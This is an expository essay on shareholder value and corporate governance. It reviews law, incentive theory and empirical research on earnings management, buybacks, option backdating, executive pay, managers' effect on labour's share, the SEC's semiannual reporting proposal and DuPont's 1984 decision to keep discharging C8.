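The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* that SB 21 protects directors and controlling shareholders who meet its conditions from damages and from court orders against the deal. Bell, Kristy and colleagues connect the decision in *Open for Business* to concern that companies might leave Delaware.

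These changes mainly affect disputes between controlling shareholders and other shareholders. They give workers and the public no new legal claims. The stated duty to shareholders remains, but shareholders have less power to enforce it.

### What the law can explain

The duty is much older than the pursuit of shareholder value. Laster traces it to the early nineteenth century and finds that it did not change during the managerial decades. In 1932, the law professor Merrick Dodd argued that corporations should also serve society, but he accepted that the law at the time required directors to serve stockholders. Berle, who had argued against him, conceded in 1954 that Dodd had won. Laster takes Berle to mean that managers' attitudes had changed, not the law.

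For decades, managers described themselves as brokers among many groups. Later managers cited their legal duty as the reason to put shareholders first, but that duty was much the same as before, so it cannot explain the change. Other parts of the law mattered more. Only shareholders elect directors, and while a company is solvent, only they can sue on its behalf for a breach of duty. The power to elect directors made hostile takeovers possible.

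Belief in a stricter legal duty probably helped shareholder value last as the corporate objective. Most textbooks on business associations include *Dodge v. Ford*, and Rhee (2023) counts 1,145 citations of it in law reviews. In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge defends the case and observes that its statement of shareholder primacy has become influential independently of the case itself. An executive who believes that the law requires maximum profit may never ask how much discretion the board has, and one who wants to close a factory can blame the law for the decision.

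However, citations show what law professors write about, not what directors believe. The belief that the law requires shareholder value is also too old to explain the change by itself, since *Dodge v. Ford* was sixty years old when the corporate raiders arrived. Takeovers and equity pay better explain why managers began to pursue the share price, and neither depended on a court order.

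## Raising the share price without raising the value of the firm

Takeovers and equity pay made executives care about the share price. This helps shareholders in the long run only if the price follows the value of the company. But an executive can sometimes raise the price with a decision that makes the company worth less, such as putting off maintenance that investors cannot see. There is good evidence that particular companies have done this at particular times, but much weaker evidence that companies do it often enough to hold back the whole American economy.

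### Two tasks and one bonus

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed how paying for one task can damage another. Economists had usually modelled an agent with a single task, so a stronger incentive produced more of the desired effort. Holmström and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks that compete for the same time.

Suppose a manager divides the week between selling existing products and developing new ones. In dollars, s hours of selling and d hours of development are worth 1,000√s + 1,000√d to the company, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The company can measure the value of the selling but not the development. If paid only a salary, the manager willingly works 50 hours and does not mind how they are divided. The company therefore asks for an even split, and the manager agrees.

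The company then offers the manager 40% of the measured value. Development now earns the manager nothing, so they spend every hour selling, and they also work longer. If they want at least $25 for each hour beyond 50, they stop at 64 hours, where another hour adds about $62.50 to the measured value and earns them $25.

| Pay | Hours selling | Hours developing | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
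| Salary only | 25 | 25 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Salary plus 40% of measured value | 64 | 0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Before the company pays the bonus, the measured value has risen by 60% and the total value has fallen by 20%. The manager has worked harder and broken no rule. A bonus of 1% would also have led the manager to stop spending time on development, because this manager had no preference between the tasks. A manager who enjoyed developing products would need a larger bonus to give it up.

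Agents like this one will generally work on both tasks only if an extra hour on either brings the same reward. A company that needs both but can measure only one may therefore do best to pay a flat salary or give the tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even when their employer can measure part of their work well.

A share price should be a better measure than the sales figure in the example, because investors will pay for products still in development. But investors have to know about those products. Companies publish what they spend on research and development (R&D), but outsiders find it harder to judge whether the research is any good, or whether a company has skipped repairs at its factories.

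### Missing a forecast by a penny

Investors learn a good deal from quarterly earnings, which they compare with analysts' forecasts. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* cites research showing that when a company beats the forecast, its shares gain on average 5.5% more that quarter than those of companies of similar size. When it misses, they do about 5% worse.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if they looked likely to miss a quarterly earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance. More than 55% would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Almost 40% would record revenue early where the accounting rules gave them a choice, or offer customers incentives to buy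 sooner. Changing accounting assumptions was the least popular option. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother, though most of them only a small amount.

These answers describe what a company might do, not how much value companies actually lost. Still, executives had little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad. Their preference for cutting real spending over adjusting the accounts also makes sense, because an auditor can object to a doubtful accounting assumption but has no grounds to object to postponing a roof repair.

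This behaviour may continue even if investors see through it, as the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) explained in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Suppose investors believe that every company inflates its quarterly earnings by 5 cents a share at the expense of later profits, so they subtract 5 cents from whatever a company reports. If a company earns $1.00 and reports $1.00, investors will think it earned 95 cents. It therefore inflates its figure to $1.05, and investors correctly conclude that it earned $1.00. The share price is accurate, but the company has still given up later profits.

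Jensen adds that the practice is hard to stop once it starts. A sale moved from April to March leaves the next quarter one sale short, and that quarter's target is usually no lower.

### Shares that cost too much

Manne's theory of takeovers dealt with companies whose shares were too cheap. Jensen had defended those takeovers for years, but after the stock market boom of the late 1990s he argued that greatly overpriced shares could do more damage than underpriced ones.

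Suppose a business can earn $3 billion a year and investors require a return of 10%, so it is worth $30 billion. If investors price it at $70 billion, they are counting on about $7 billion a year, which the managers can deliver only by luck. Jensen compared the experience of being overpriced to heroin. At first it is pleasant, because the press admires the chief executive, executives' options are valuable, and the company can raise money easily.

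Eventually the managers run out of good projects and turn to bad ones that look like growth. They buy other companies with their overpriced shares, spend heavily on fashionable ventures, and in the end may falsify the accounts. They could tell the board that the share price is too high, but Jensen thought a board would probably respond by looking for someone who promised to justify the price.

The figures in the example are Jensen's guesses about Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. He thought Enron had a sound business worth about $30 billion when the market valued the company at $70 billion. The other $40 billion was overvaluation that would have disappeared anyway. The managers tried to defend it and destroyed the $30 billion as well.

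Jensen found broader support in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), a study of how share prices moved in the three days around acquisition announcements. Buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion over these three-day periods from 1998 to 2001, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The losses were concentrated in 87 deals, whose buyers had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares.

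In those deals, shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar the company spent. Overpaying alone cannot explain this, since a buyer who gets nothing for a dollar loses only a dollar. Investors must also have lowered their opinion of the buyer's existing business. This fits Jensen's theory that the buyers were overvalued, but then much of the $240 billion was probably the correction of a mistaken price, so it is not a good estimate of the real value that managers destroyed.

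Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, is Jensen's clearest case of real damage. It bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion between 1997 and 2001, paying for many of them with its own shares, and later closed most of what it had bought. Jensen puts the cost to its shareholders at $44.5 billion. He gets this figure by taking the company's value in October 1997, adding a return of 12% a year, and subtracting what Nortel was worth at the end of 2001. He therefore blames the managers for the whole shortfall, although the entire telecommunications industry had crashed, and assumes that the 1997 price was right. The closures are better evidence of damage, because they ended businesses that might have survived on their own.

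The usual remedies do not work when a company is overpriced. A raider cannot make money by buying the company and bringing its price down. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, did not stop the boom. Equity pay, which Jensen had strongly recommended in 1990, was in his words "like throwing gasoline on a fire", because it gave executives more to lose from a correction. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck left the problem to boards of directors in *CEO Pay . . . and how to fix it* (2005), but conceded that few boards had been strong enough to deal with it.

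Jensen suggested that boards talk to short sellers, that executives talk down a price they know to be too high, and that companies limit how soon executives can cash in their shares. He did not think these measures were enough, and wrote that for the first time in his career he could not offer "a simple incentive story that will resolve the problem."

### Restated accounts

If equity pay tempts executives to misreport, those with more of it should misreport more. Burns and Kedia (2006) tested this in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, using more than 200 companies in the S&P 1500 index that had to publish corrected accounts. Misreporting was more likely where the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such relationship for shares, salary, bonuses or long-term incentive payments. Their explanation was that options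 limit the executive's loss if someone discovers the misreporting and the price collapses, which is also why options encourage gambles on strategy.

Jensen cites another study, by Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, of 100 companies that restated their earnings in 2000 and 2001. Their chief executives held an average of $30.1 million in options that were already profitable to exercise, compared with $2.3 million at 100 similar companies with no restatement. We would expect some of this difference even if the options had no influence, because false accounts raise the share price, which makes options more valuable. Jensen wanted to see whether companies with more equity pay were more likely to restate.

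Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) came closer to that comparison in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* by matching chief executives whose companies and circumstances were similar but whose equity incentives differed. Accounting irregularities were no more likely at the companies of those with stronger incentives, and by some measures were less likely. So the link between options and misreporting may partly reflect the kind of company that grants many options, such as a fast-growing one with high expectations to meet.

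### Backdated options

The evidence that companies manipulated the options themselves is stronger. Suppose a board grants ordinary options on 100,000 shares on June 30, when the price is $50, but dates the documents April 15 to set the exercise price at that day's $40. The executive starts with an undisclosed gain of $1 million and can collect it even if neither the company's value nor its share price rises. Under the old accounting rules, the false date also let the company avoid recording the grant as an expense.

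Researchers noticed that share prices tended to fall just before companies granted options and rise just afterwards. Boards may have been timing grants around news, or choosing the grant dates later. Heron and Lie (2007) tested these explanations in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?* by studying a rule change. From August 29, 2002, executives had to report a grant within two business days, which left little time to look back for a better date. The price pattern then became much weaker. What remained was mostly in the period between the stated grant date and the report, and it was stronger for grants that executives reported late.

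In a second study, published in 2009, Heron and Lie estimated how common the practice was. If companies chose grant dates honestly, shares should do better in the weeks after a grant than in the weeks before about half the time. Heron and Lie used the excess over that to estimate how many grants were manipulated, though this method can't identify which ones. They estimated that 29% of companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005. Among unscheduled grants with an exercise price at the market price, they estimated that 23% were manipulated before the new reporting deadline and 10% after it, so the deadline removed a good part of the problem without changing anyone's pay.

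### Cutting investment as shares vest

Misreporting is illegal and someone may discover it, but a company can legally cut investment, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has dropped a bad project or a good one. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) uses the dates when chief executives' shares vest to tell these cases apart. Chief executives tend to sell shares soon after they vest, so they should care most about the share price in a quarter when many of their shares vest. Boards usually set those dates years earlier, so the dates should have little to do with how good the company's current projects are.

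Companies increased their R&D and capital spending more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. In an early version of the study, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vesting equity reduced the growth of R&D by 0.11% of the company's assets, more than a third of average R&D growth. The companies were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin.

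An executive who was only eliminating waste would have no reason to cut more in the quarter when their own shares vested, so the study is some of the best evidence that the share price can distort decisions. But it measures a change in the timing of spending and does not establish how much the companies lost in the long run. Some of the spending may have resumed a few months later.

How long executives must wait may therefore matter more than how much equity they receive. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies where such a proposal narrowly passed later performed better and spent more on R&D than companies where one narrowly failed.

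### Buybacks that rescue a forecast

A company can also meet a forecast for earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. Suppose analysts expect $1.00 for the quarter and the company is on course to earn $99 million on 100 million shares, or 99 cents a share. At the start of the quarter it spends $100 million buying back 2 million shares at $50 each. The money would have earned $1 million in interest, so profit falls to $98 million. But there are now only 98 million shares, so earnings per share rise to $1.00 and the company meets the forecast.

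Many buybacks have nothing to do with forecasts. A company with more cash than good projects serves its shareholders by returning the money, so comparing companies that buy back shares with those that don't is a poor test of whether buybacks reduce investment. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) compares companies that, without a buyback, would have just missed the forecast with companies that would have just met it. Which side of the forecast a company falls on is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

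Companies about to miss an earnings forecast were much more likely to buy back enough shares to raise their earnings per share. Over the following year, these extra buybacks were associated with cuts of about 10% in capital spending, 5% in employment and 3% in R&D. The companies seem to have given up investment and jobs for a penny of earnings per share. The result applies to companies close to a forecast, so one cannot scale it up to estimate the effect of all buybacks by American companies.

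### Listed companies and private ones

A broader test is to compare listed companies with private ones, which have no share price. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) used data from the accountants of private American firms and matched these firms with listed firms of similar size in the same industry. The private firms invested roughly 7% of their assets each year and the listed firms roughly 4%. Private firms also responded much more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. This difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to news about earnings, which suggests that market pressure was at least part of the cause.

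However, listed and private firms differ in other ways. An owner-manager may invest too much out of pride or optimism, as agency theorists would expect, or may keep a firm private because its plans are hard to explain to outsiders. The comparison also concentrated on physical assets and acquisitions, because the database did not report R&D separately. Naomi Feldman and colleagues later compared the two kinds of company using American tax returns, which do record research spending. They found that listed companies invested more overall, largely because they did more R&D, which makes it hard to describe them as short-sighted even if they invest less in physical assets.

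### From reinvesting profits to paying them out

*Maximizing shareholder value* (Lazonick and O'Sullivan, 2000) makes the most ambitious claim, that shareholder value changed how American companies in general use their money. It argues that large companies used to "retain and reinvest", keeping both their profits and their workers and using them to expand. In the 1980s they began to "downsize and distribute", cutting jobs and paying more to shareholders to raise the return on equity. The fifty largest industrial companies employed 6.4 million people in 1969, or 7.5% of the civilian labour force. By 1991 they employed 5.2 million, or 4.2%.

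These numbers show that the largest companies shrank, but not why. Lazonick and O'Sullivan themselves say the old approach was already failing in the 1970s because of overexpansion and Japanese competition, so some downsizing would probably have happened under any objective.

Lazonick later calculated in *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014) that 449 large companies spent 54% of their earnings on buybacks from 2003 to 2012 and another 37% on dividends, leaving little of those earnings for investment. Fried and Wang replied in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* that companies also raise money by issuing shares, and that cash paid out by large, mature companies can go to younger ones. Counting all listed companies and subtracting the value of newly issued shares, they put payouts at about 41% of profits from 2007 to 2016. Earnings are also calculated after R&D spending, so a company that pays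 out all its earnings may still spend heavily on research.

### Looking for the damage in national figures

The economist Steven Kaplan points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that critics have been warning about short-termism since about 1980. If they had been right, decades of short-termism should have reduced profits, but profits were close to a record share of the economy when he wrote in 2017. He also argues that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned exceptional returns by financing them, and over most of the period they did not. Investors were also paying high prices for companies that would not earn profits until far in the future, if ever.

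Mark Roe makes a similar case in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). American spending on R&D has risen as a share of the economy. Investment in equipment and buildings was weak after the 2008 financial crisis, but it was also weak in Europe and Japan, where stock markets have less influence over managers. Companies borrowed much of the money they paid out in buybacks, so their cash holdings did not shrink.

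These are good reasons to doubt that the stock market has crippled American industry, but weaker evidence that it has done no harm. R&D might have grown faster without pressure from investors, and profits can rise because companies face less competition or pay lower wages. High share prices are also weak evidence, because the debate is about whether share prices can be trusted.

Reddy and Rabinovich (2022), in *Debunking the short-termist thesis in financialization studies*, looked for the effect in individual listed American non-financial firms from 1998 to 2018. They asked whether firms under more pressure from shareholders invested less and paid out more, and whether those firms later lost market share, profitability or productivity. The second question matters because Jensen and Lazonick would both expect shareholder pressure to reduce investment, but Jensen would expect the company to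 benefit by dropping its worst projects.

They measured pressure by who owned the shares and how easily those owners could influence the board, and by how managers' own interests were arranged, including how much of their pay came in stock and options. Neither measure had a consistent effect on spending or performance in general. Large holdings by institutions that keep their shares for a long time did go with lower investment and higher payouts. But an increase of one standard deviation in such holdings reduced the rate of investment by only about 0.3%, far less than the ordinary differences between companies.

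Only ownership by hedge funds, which often buy a stake to demand changes, was associated with worse results on all three measures of performance. But Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang studied about 2,000 interventions by activist hedge funds and found no decline in performance over the following five years. In Reddy and Rabinovich's data, ownership by the three largest index fund managers, which hold shares in almost every listed company, was associated with higher R&D spending.

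Reddy and Rabinovich also point to Amazon, which lost money in almost half its quarters up to 2013 while investors kept supporting its expansion. Shareholders can evidently be patient when they believe in a company's plans.

The study compares companies under more pressure with companies under less, which limits how well it can test Lazonick and O'Sullivan's thesis. The change they describe had mostly happened by 1998. If executives everywhere had adopted the same priorities by then, there would be little difference left to find. The study also provides little evidence about the threat of hostile takeover, which had largely disappeared.

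Reddy and Rabinovich's results on pay are compatible with Edmans and colleagues' findings on vesting, because the former measured how much of an executive's pay came in equity and the latter measured when the executive could sell it. Small national effects can also coexist with real distortions inside companies. If each year some companies cut their research spending by 3% to meet a forecast, the national total will barely change.

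### Reporting twice a year

If quarterly targets cause the trouble, one possible remedy is to report less often. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed to let companies choose between filing quarterly reports and filing a half-yearly report with the same kinds of information (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*).

The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information* sets out the argument about short-termism, that frequent reports may lead managers to focus on quarterly profit at the expense of later profit, and that investors may overreact to an event that affects only one quarter. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, gave more weight to flexibility. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) presents the proposal to allow semiannual reporting as part of a plan to encourage companies to go public and stay public.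 Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins SEC Nears Proposal to Allow Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* describes him as agnostic about how often companies should report.

The evidence on frequent reporting is mixed. American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between the 1950s and about 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) found in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* that companies cut their investment in fixed assets after they began to report more often. But the additional reports seem to have helped investors predict later earnings. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that neither change had a noticeable effect on investment, and that fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped issuing quarterly updates by the end of 2015.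 Making the updates optional may change little if companies fear that investors will take stopping them as a sign of bad news.

Many investors oppose the change, even though it might be expected to free them from short-term thinking. CII, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objects in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that the change would make it harder to follow a company's performance over time. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that it would widen gaps in information and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Executives would also have more time to trade on what they knew, or to conceal it.

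The SEC (2026) asked for comments by July 6. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 and says 99% were opposed. Zach (2026) says in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever met so much opposition. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that several Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms. The rule was still a proposal then, and companies must keep reporting every quarter unless the SEC adopts it.

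## Effects on workers, the public and investors

Pursuing shareholder value can also harm workers and neighbours when the share price is accurate and the company really has become more valuable, because the measure leaves out the effects on them. Economists have looked for this harm in payroll records and, for one chemical company, in thousands of internal documents that emerged in court.

### What restructuring achieved

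Many companies did become more valuable. Holmström and Kaplan (2001), in *Corporate Governance and Merger Activity in the United States*, look for evidence in leveraged buyouts. In these deals, investors buy all of a company's shares, mostly with borrowed money, and take the company off the stock exchange. The buyouts combined several remedies from agency theory. The chief executive's stake rose from 1.4% of the company to 6.4%, heavy debts left little cash to waste, and investors with a lot of their own money at risk dominated a small board.

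Buyouts in the first half of the 1980s raised operating profits, and few of the companies defaulted. About a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 ended in default. Holmström and Kaplan argue that profits generally improved in the later deals too, but not by enough to pay off the enormous debts.

Campeau's purchase of Federated Department Stores in 1988 created value even though it ruined the buyer. Federated's shares and debt were worth $4.25 billion at the start of that year. By the time Federated left bankruptcy in 1992, it had returned about $5.85 billion, after adjusting for the rise in the stock market, a gain of $1.6 billion. But Campeau had paid $7.67 billion, so the sellers gained about $3.4 billion, while Campeau and its lenders lost about $1.8 billion.

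It is less clear how much of the improvement came from pursuing shareholder value. Holmström and Kaplan thought that deregulation and new information technology had opened a gap between what companies earned and what they could earn, and that financial markets were good at forcing companies to close it. Family firms, whose owners were in charge, did not seem to respond very differently from large public companies. This suggests that many managers did not know what to do, rather than that they ignored their owners. Holmström and Kaplan also thought that shareholder value might become less dominant once companies had less need to restructure.

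Profits and company value are incomplete measures of efficiency, because a pay cut can raise both without making the company more efficient. Holmström and Kaplan believe that efficiency gains, not transfers from other groups, explain the takeovers of the 1980s, and pay cuts do seem to have been a small part of the gains in most hostile bids. But takeovers are unusual, and most workers' pay depends on managers who never face one.

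### Pay under business graduates

In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2025), Acemoglu, He and le Maire compared chief executives with and without business degrees. Business schools increasingly taught that managers should maximize shareholder value, so the degree is a rough sign that a manager had learned to think this way. The economists compared 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 mostly private Danish firms that appointed a business graduate as chief executive for the first time with firms of similar size, in the same industry and region, whose managers had no business degree.

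| Change after a business graduate took over | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker, after five years | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Labour share, after five years | −5 percentage points | −3.4 percentage points |
| Sales, employment and investment | No significant change | No significant change |
| Profit as a percentage of assets | +1.6 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |

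The labour share, the part of the value a company adds that goes to its workers, fell relative to the comparison firms. Business graduates did not usually cut wages outright, but pay grew more slowly under them. The American companies they ran paid out more to shareholders, and their shares returned about 5% more. Since output did not rise, the extra profit seems to have come mainly from slower pay growth.

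Workers, especially better-paid ones, also became more likely to leave. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that losing skilled staff may have cancelled out any improvements the new managers made. They contrast this with research on private equity buyouts, which also lowered workers' earnings but appear to have raised productivity.

### Did the managers cause it?

Pay was not already growing more slowly before companies appointed business graduates. This is evidence against the explanation that boards chose them because the companies were in trouble and needed to cut costs. The results were also similar when the previous manager had retired or died, events that a board does not choose. In Denmark, appointments after 276 retirements and 14 deaths led to a 3% fall in workers' earnings over five years.

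Because the board still chooses the successor, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at American boards before a chief executive retired. Boards with more business graduates among their outside directors were much more likely to appoint a business graduate as chief executive, yet pay at their companies had not been growing more slowly beforehand. Estimates based on this difference also showed that workers earned less under business graduates, with no significant change in sales, employment or investment. Some of these boards may have been waiting for a chance to hold down pay, but even they seem to have expected a business graduate to be better at it.

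A change of manager does not explain the result by itself, because there was no similar effect when both the old and new managers lacked a business degree. In Denmark, appointing an economics graduate also had no similar effect.

Danish exports provide a different test. If Germany starts importing more pumps from all over the world, a Danish firm that already sells pumps there will probably benefit, whoever runs it. When this kind of demand raised value added per worker by 10%, hourly wages rose by 1.7% in firms without a business graduate in charge, but did not rise in firms run by business graduates. Neither kind of manager cut wages when exports fell. They differed in whether they shared unexpected gains with workers, which economists call rent-sharing.

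These tests make it likely that the managers caused the change in pay, but they do not prove that shareholder value was the reason. Business schools also taught "lean" management, which aims to find and remove unnecessary costs. After a business graduate took over, American companies' annual reports put more emphasis on both shareholder value and lean management. In Denmark, earnings fell by 3.6% under managers who had received their degrees after 1980 and by 1.1% under those with older degrees. This difference fits the spread of shareholder value, but lean management spread in the same period.

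Business schools may also attract people who were already less inclined to share profits. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tried to rule out this explanation by using the influence of role models on Danes' choice of degree, and concluded that the education itself mattered. The 2025 version leaves the question to a separate study.

Most of the Danish firms had no share price, so their managers had no raiders to fear and few could expect stock options, yet workers' pay still grew more slowly. Managers' beliefs about their job may therefore affect workers even without the takeovers and equity pay that spread shareholder value as an objective in America.

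It is a separate question whether the workers were entitled to what they lost. In the United States, the companies that appointed business graduates had been paying workers more than similar firms did. A follower of Friedman could say that the previous managers had been generous with the owners' money. Blair and Stout could answer that the workers had helped to create the profits and had a claim to part of them. The data show a transfer from workers to owners with no visible gain in output, so they give no reason to prefer the new division as more efficient.

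### Why labour's share fell nationally

In the United States, the labour share of private business income fell from about 65% in the 1980s to below 60%. The fraction of listed companies' employees who worked under a business graduate rose from 35% in 1989 to 55% in 2016. If appointing a business graduate lowers a company's labour share by 5 points, this 20-point rise would have lowered the national share by 1 point (20% of 5), about a fifth of the total fall. In Denmark, where fewer firms switched to business graduates, the same calculation accounts for 7% of the fall.

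The American figure depends on private companies having changed in the same way as listed ones, although the listed companies in the data employed only about 15% of the workforce that the census data cover. It also depends on the 5-point effect being accurate. The labour share at the American companies may already have been falling, and when Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for this, they could not rule out that the new managers had no effect on it. But managers without business degrees may have adopted the same ideas, and a comparison between the two groups would miss that part of the change.

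Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute about a fifth of the slowdown in American wage growth to business graduates, which is harder to accept. They take the 8.4% wage loss of workers who stayed at their companies, divide it by five years, and assume that wages keep growing 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly. After thirty years, those workers would earn about 40% less than workers at other firms. If the 8.4% loss happened only once, the spread of business graduates would have lowered average wages by about 1.7% in total.

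Even if the estimate for the labour share is right, four fifths of the fall must have other causes. Companies replaced workers with machines, competed with cheaper foreign labour and faced weaker unions. The labour share can also fall even if no company changes how it treats its workers. Suppose one company pays 70% of the value it adds in wages, and a more profitable one pays 50%. If they are the same size, the overall labour share is 60%. If the more profitable company grows until it produces three quarters of their combined value added, the share falls to 55%. Economists call companies like the second one superstar firms.

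These changes are less of a problem for the comparison between managers, because trade and technology usually affect both groups of firms in an industry. Danish firms also did not buy more robots or outsource more work after appointing a business graduate. Weaker unions cannot be the full explanation either. The labour share of Danish companies fell from 69% in 1999 to 65% in 2014, even though 70% to 75% of Danish workers belonged to a union during the study period.

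The causes also interact. Business graduates had a larger effect on pay in industries that a few firms dominated, where there were probably more profits to share. In Denmark, union members lost more than other workers. So weaker competition may have created some of the profits that managers then declined to share.

### Growth and transfer in the stock market

Because wages are so much larger than profits, even a small fall in the labour share can raise share prices a great deal. From 1989 to 2017, the value of American corporate shares per person rose by 7.2% a year after inflation. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) used an economic model to estimate how much each cause contributed to this rise. An earlier version of the paper estimated a larger transfer to shareholders.

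| Source of the rise in share values, 1989–2017 | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Income shifted to shareholders, mainly from workers | 54% | 40% |
| Economic growth | 24% | 25% |
| Investors requiring less reward for risk | 11% | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 11% | 14% |

The estimate of the transfer depends on the model, but in both versions it is larger than the contribution of growth. The last two rows show that investors were willing to pay more for each dollar of expected profit, which is not evidence of better management either. The higher prices made existing shareholders richer, but people who bought later could expect lower returns.

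So most of the rise in the stock market is not evidence that shareholder value made the economy more productive. The estimate shows that income shifted to shareholders, but it doesn't explain why. Market power, technology and weaker unions could all have caused the shift without any change in managers' goals. If business graduates caused a fifth of it, as they may have done for the fall in the labour share, they would account for about 8% of the rise in share values. This figure is rough because it combines two uncertain estimates.

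### DuPont's decision in 1984

Unlike workers, who can see their pay, people who live near a factory may not know how it is affecting them. This happened around a DuPont plant in West Virginia, which from 1951 used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the surrounding air, land and water.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew about C8. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported defects in the eyes and nostrils of rat fetuses. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two were born with similar defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the public.

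In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found C8 in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives worried about losing a very profitable business and chose to carry on, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

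Shapira and Zingales calculated what each option was worth in 1984. The company had estimated that replacing C8 would put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in total. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all. They put the harm to neighbours at $369 million, a deliberately low figure that covers six diseases among 70,000 people and excludes all environmental damage.

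DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, health monitoring and fines, but most of it came decades later. Discounted to 1984 at that year's 9.8% interest rate, the $670 million it agreed to pay in 2017 was worth only about $31 million, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million. An incinerator would have cost roughly $19 million, so it would have saved the company money only if the chance of having to pay the penalties was above about 19%.

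The table shows DuPont's choice if the chance of a penalty was 10%, which makes the expected penalty $10 million. It assumes that burning the waste would have prevented the harm. The last column excludes penalties because they only move money from DuPont to other people.

| Option | DuPont's expected gain | Harm to neighbours | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Burn the waste | $1,081 million | $0 | $1,081 million |
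| Carry on as before | $1,090 million | $369 million | $731 million |

On these figures, DuPont gained about $9 million by causing $369 million of harm. An executive who wanted only to maximize the company's long-run value would have chosen to pollute. The calculation includes penalties 33 years away, so this was not short-termism.

### The chance of getting caught

Shapira and Zingales do not know what chance the executives had in mind, but argue that it was probably below 19%, because DuPont paid so much only after a series of unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers discussed C8 in emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then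 used settlement money to pay tens of thousands of residents to take blood tests, which made it possible to link C8 to disease. If each of these four events independently had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This argument is weaker than the rest of the study. Any detailed chain of events looks unlikely in hindsight, and other events might also have led to a large penalty. But independent evidence suggests that companies seldom faced punishment for hiding what they knew. When the federal Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of possible risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

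The DuPont case casts serious doubt on the premise that the law protects everyone except shareholders. The 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe and relied on companies to report any danger. DuPont had good reason not to look for danger. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study C8 further, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." The company later hired former regulators to deal with the government. Fear for their reputations did not restrain the executives either. By the time the story came out, the executives from 1984 had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the press.

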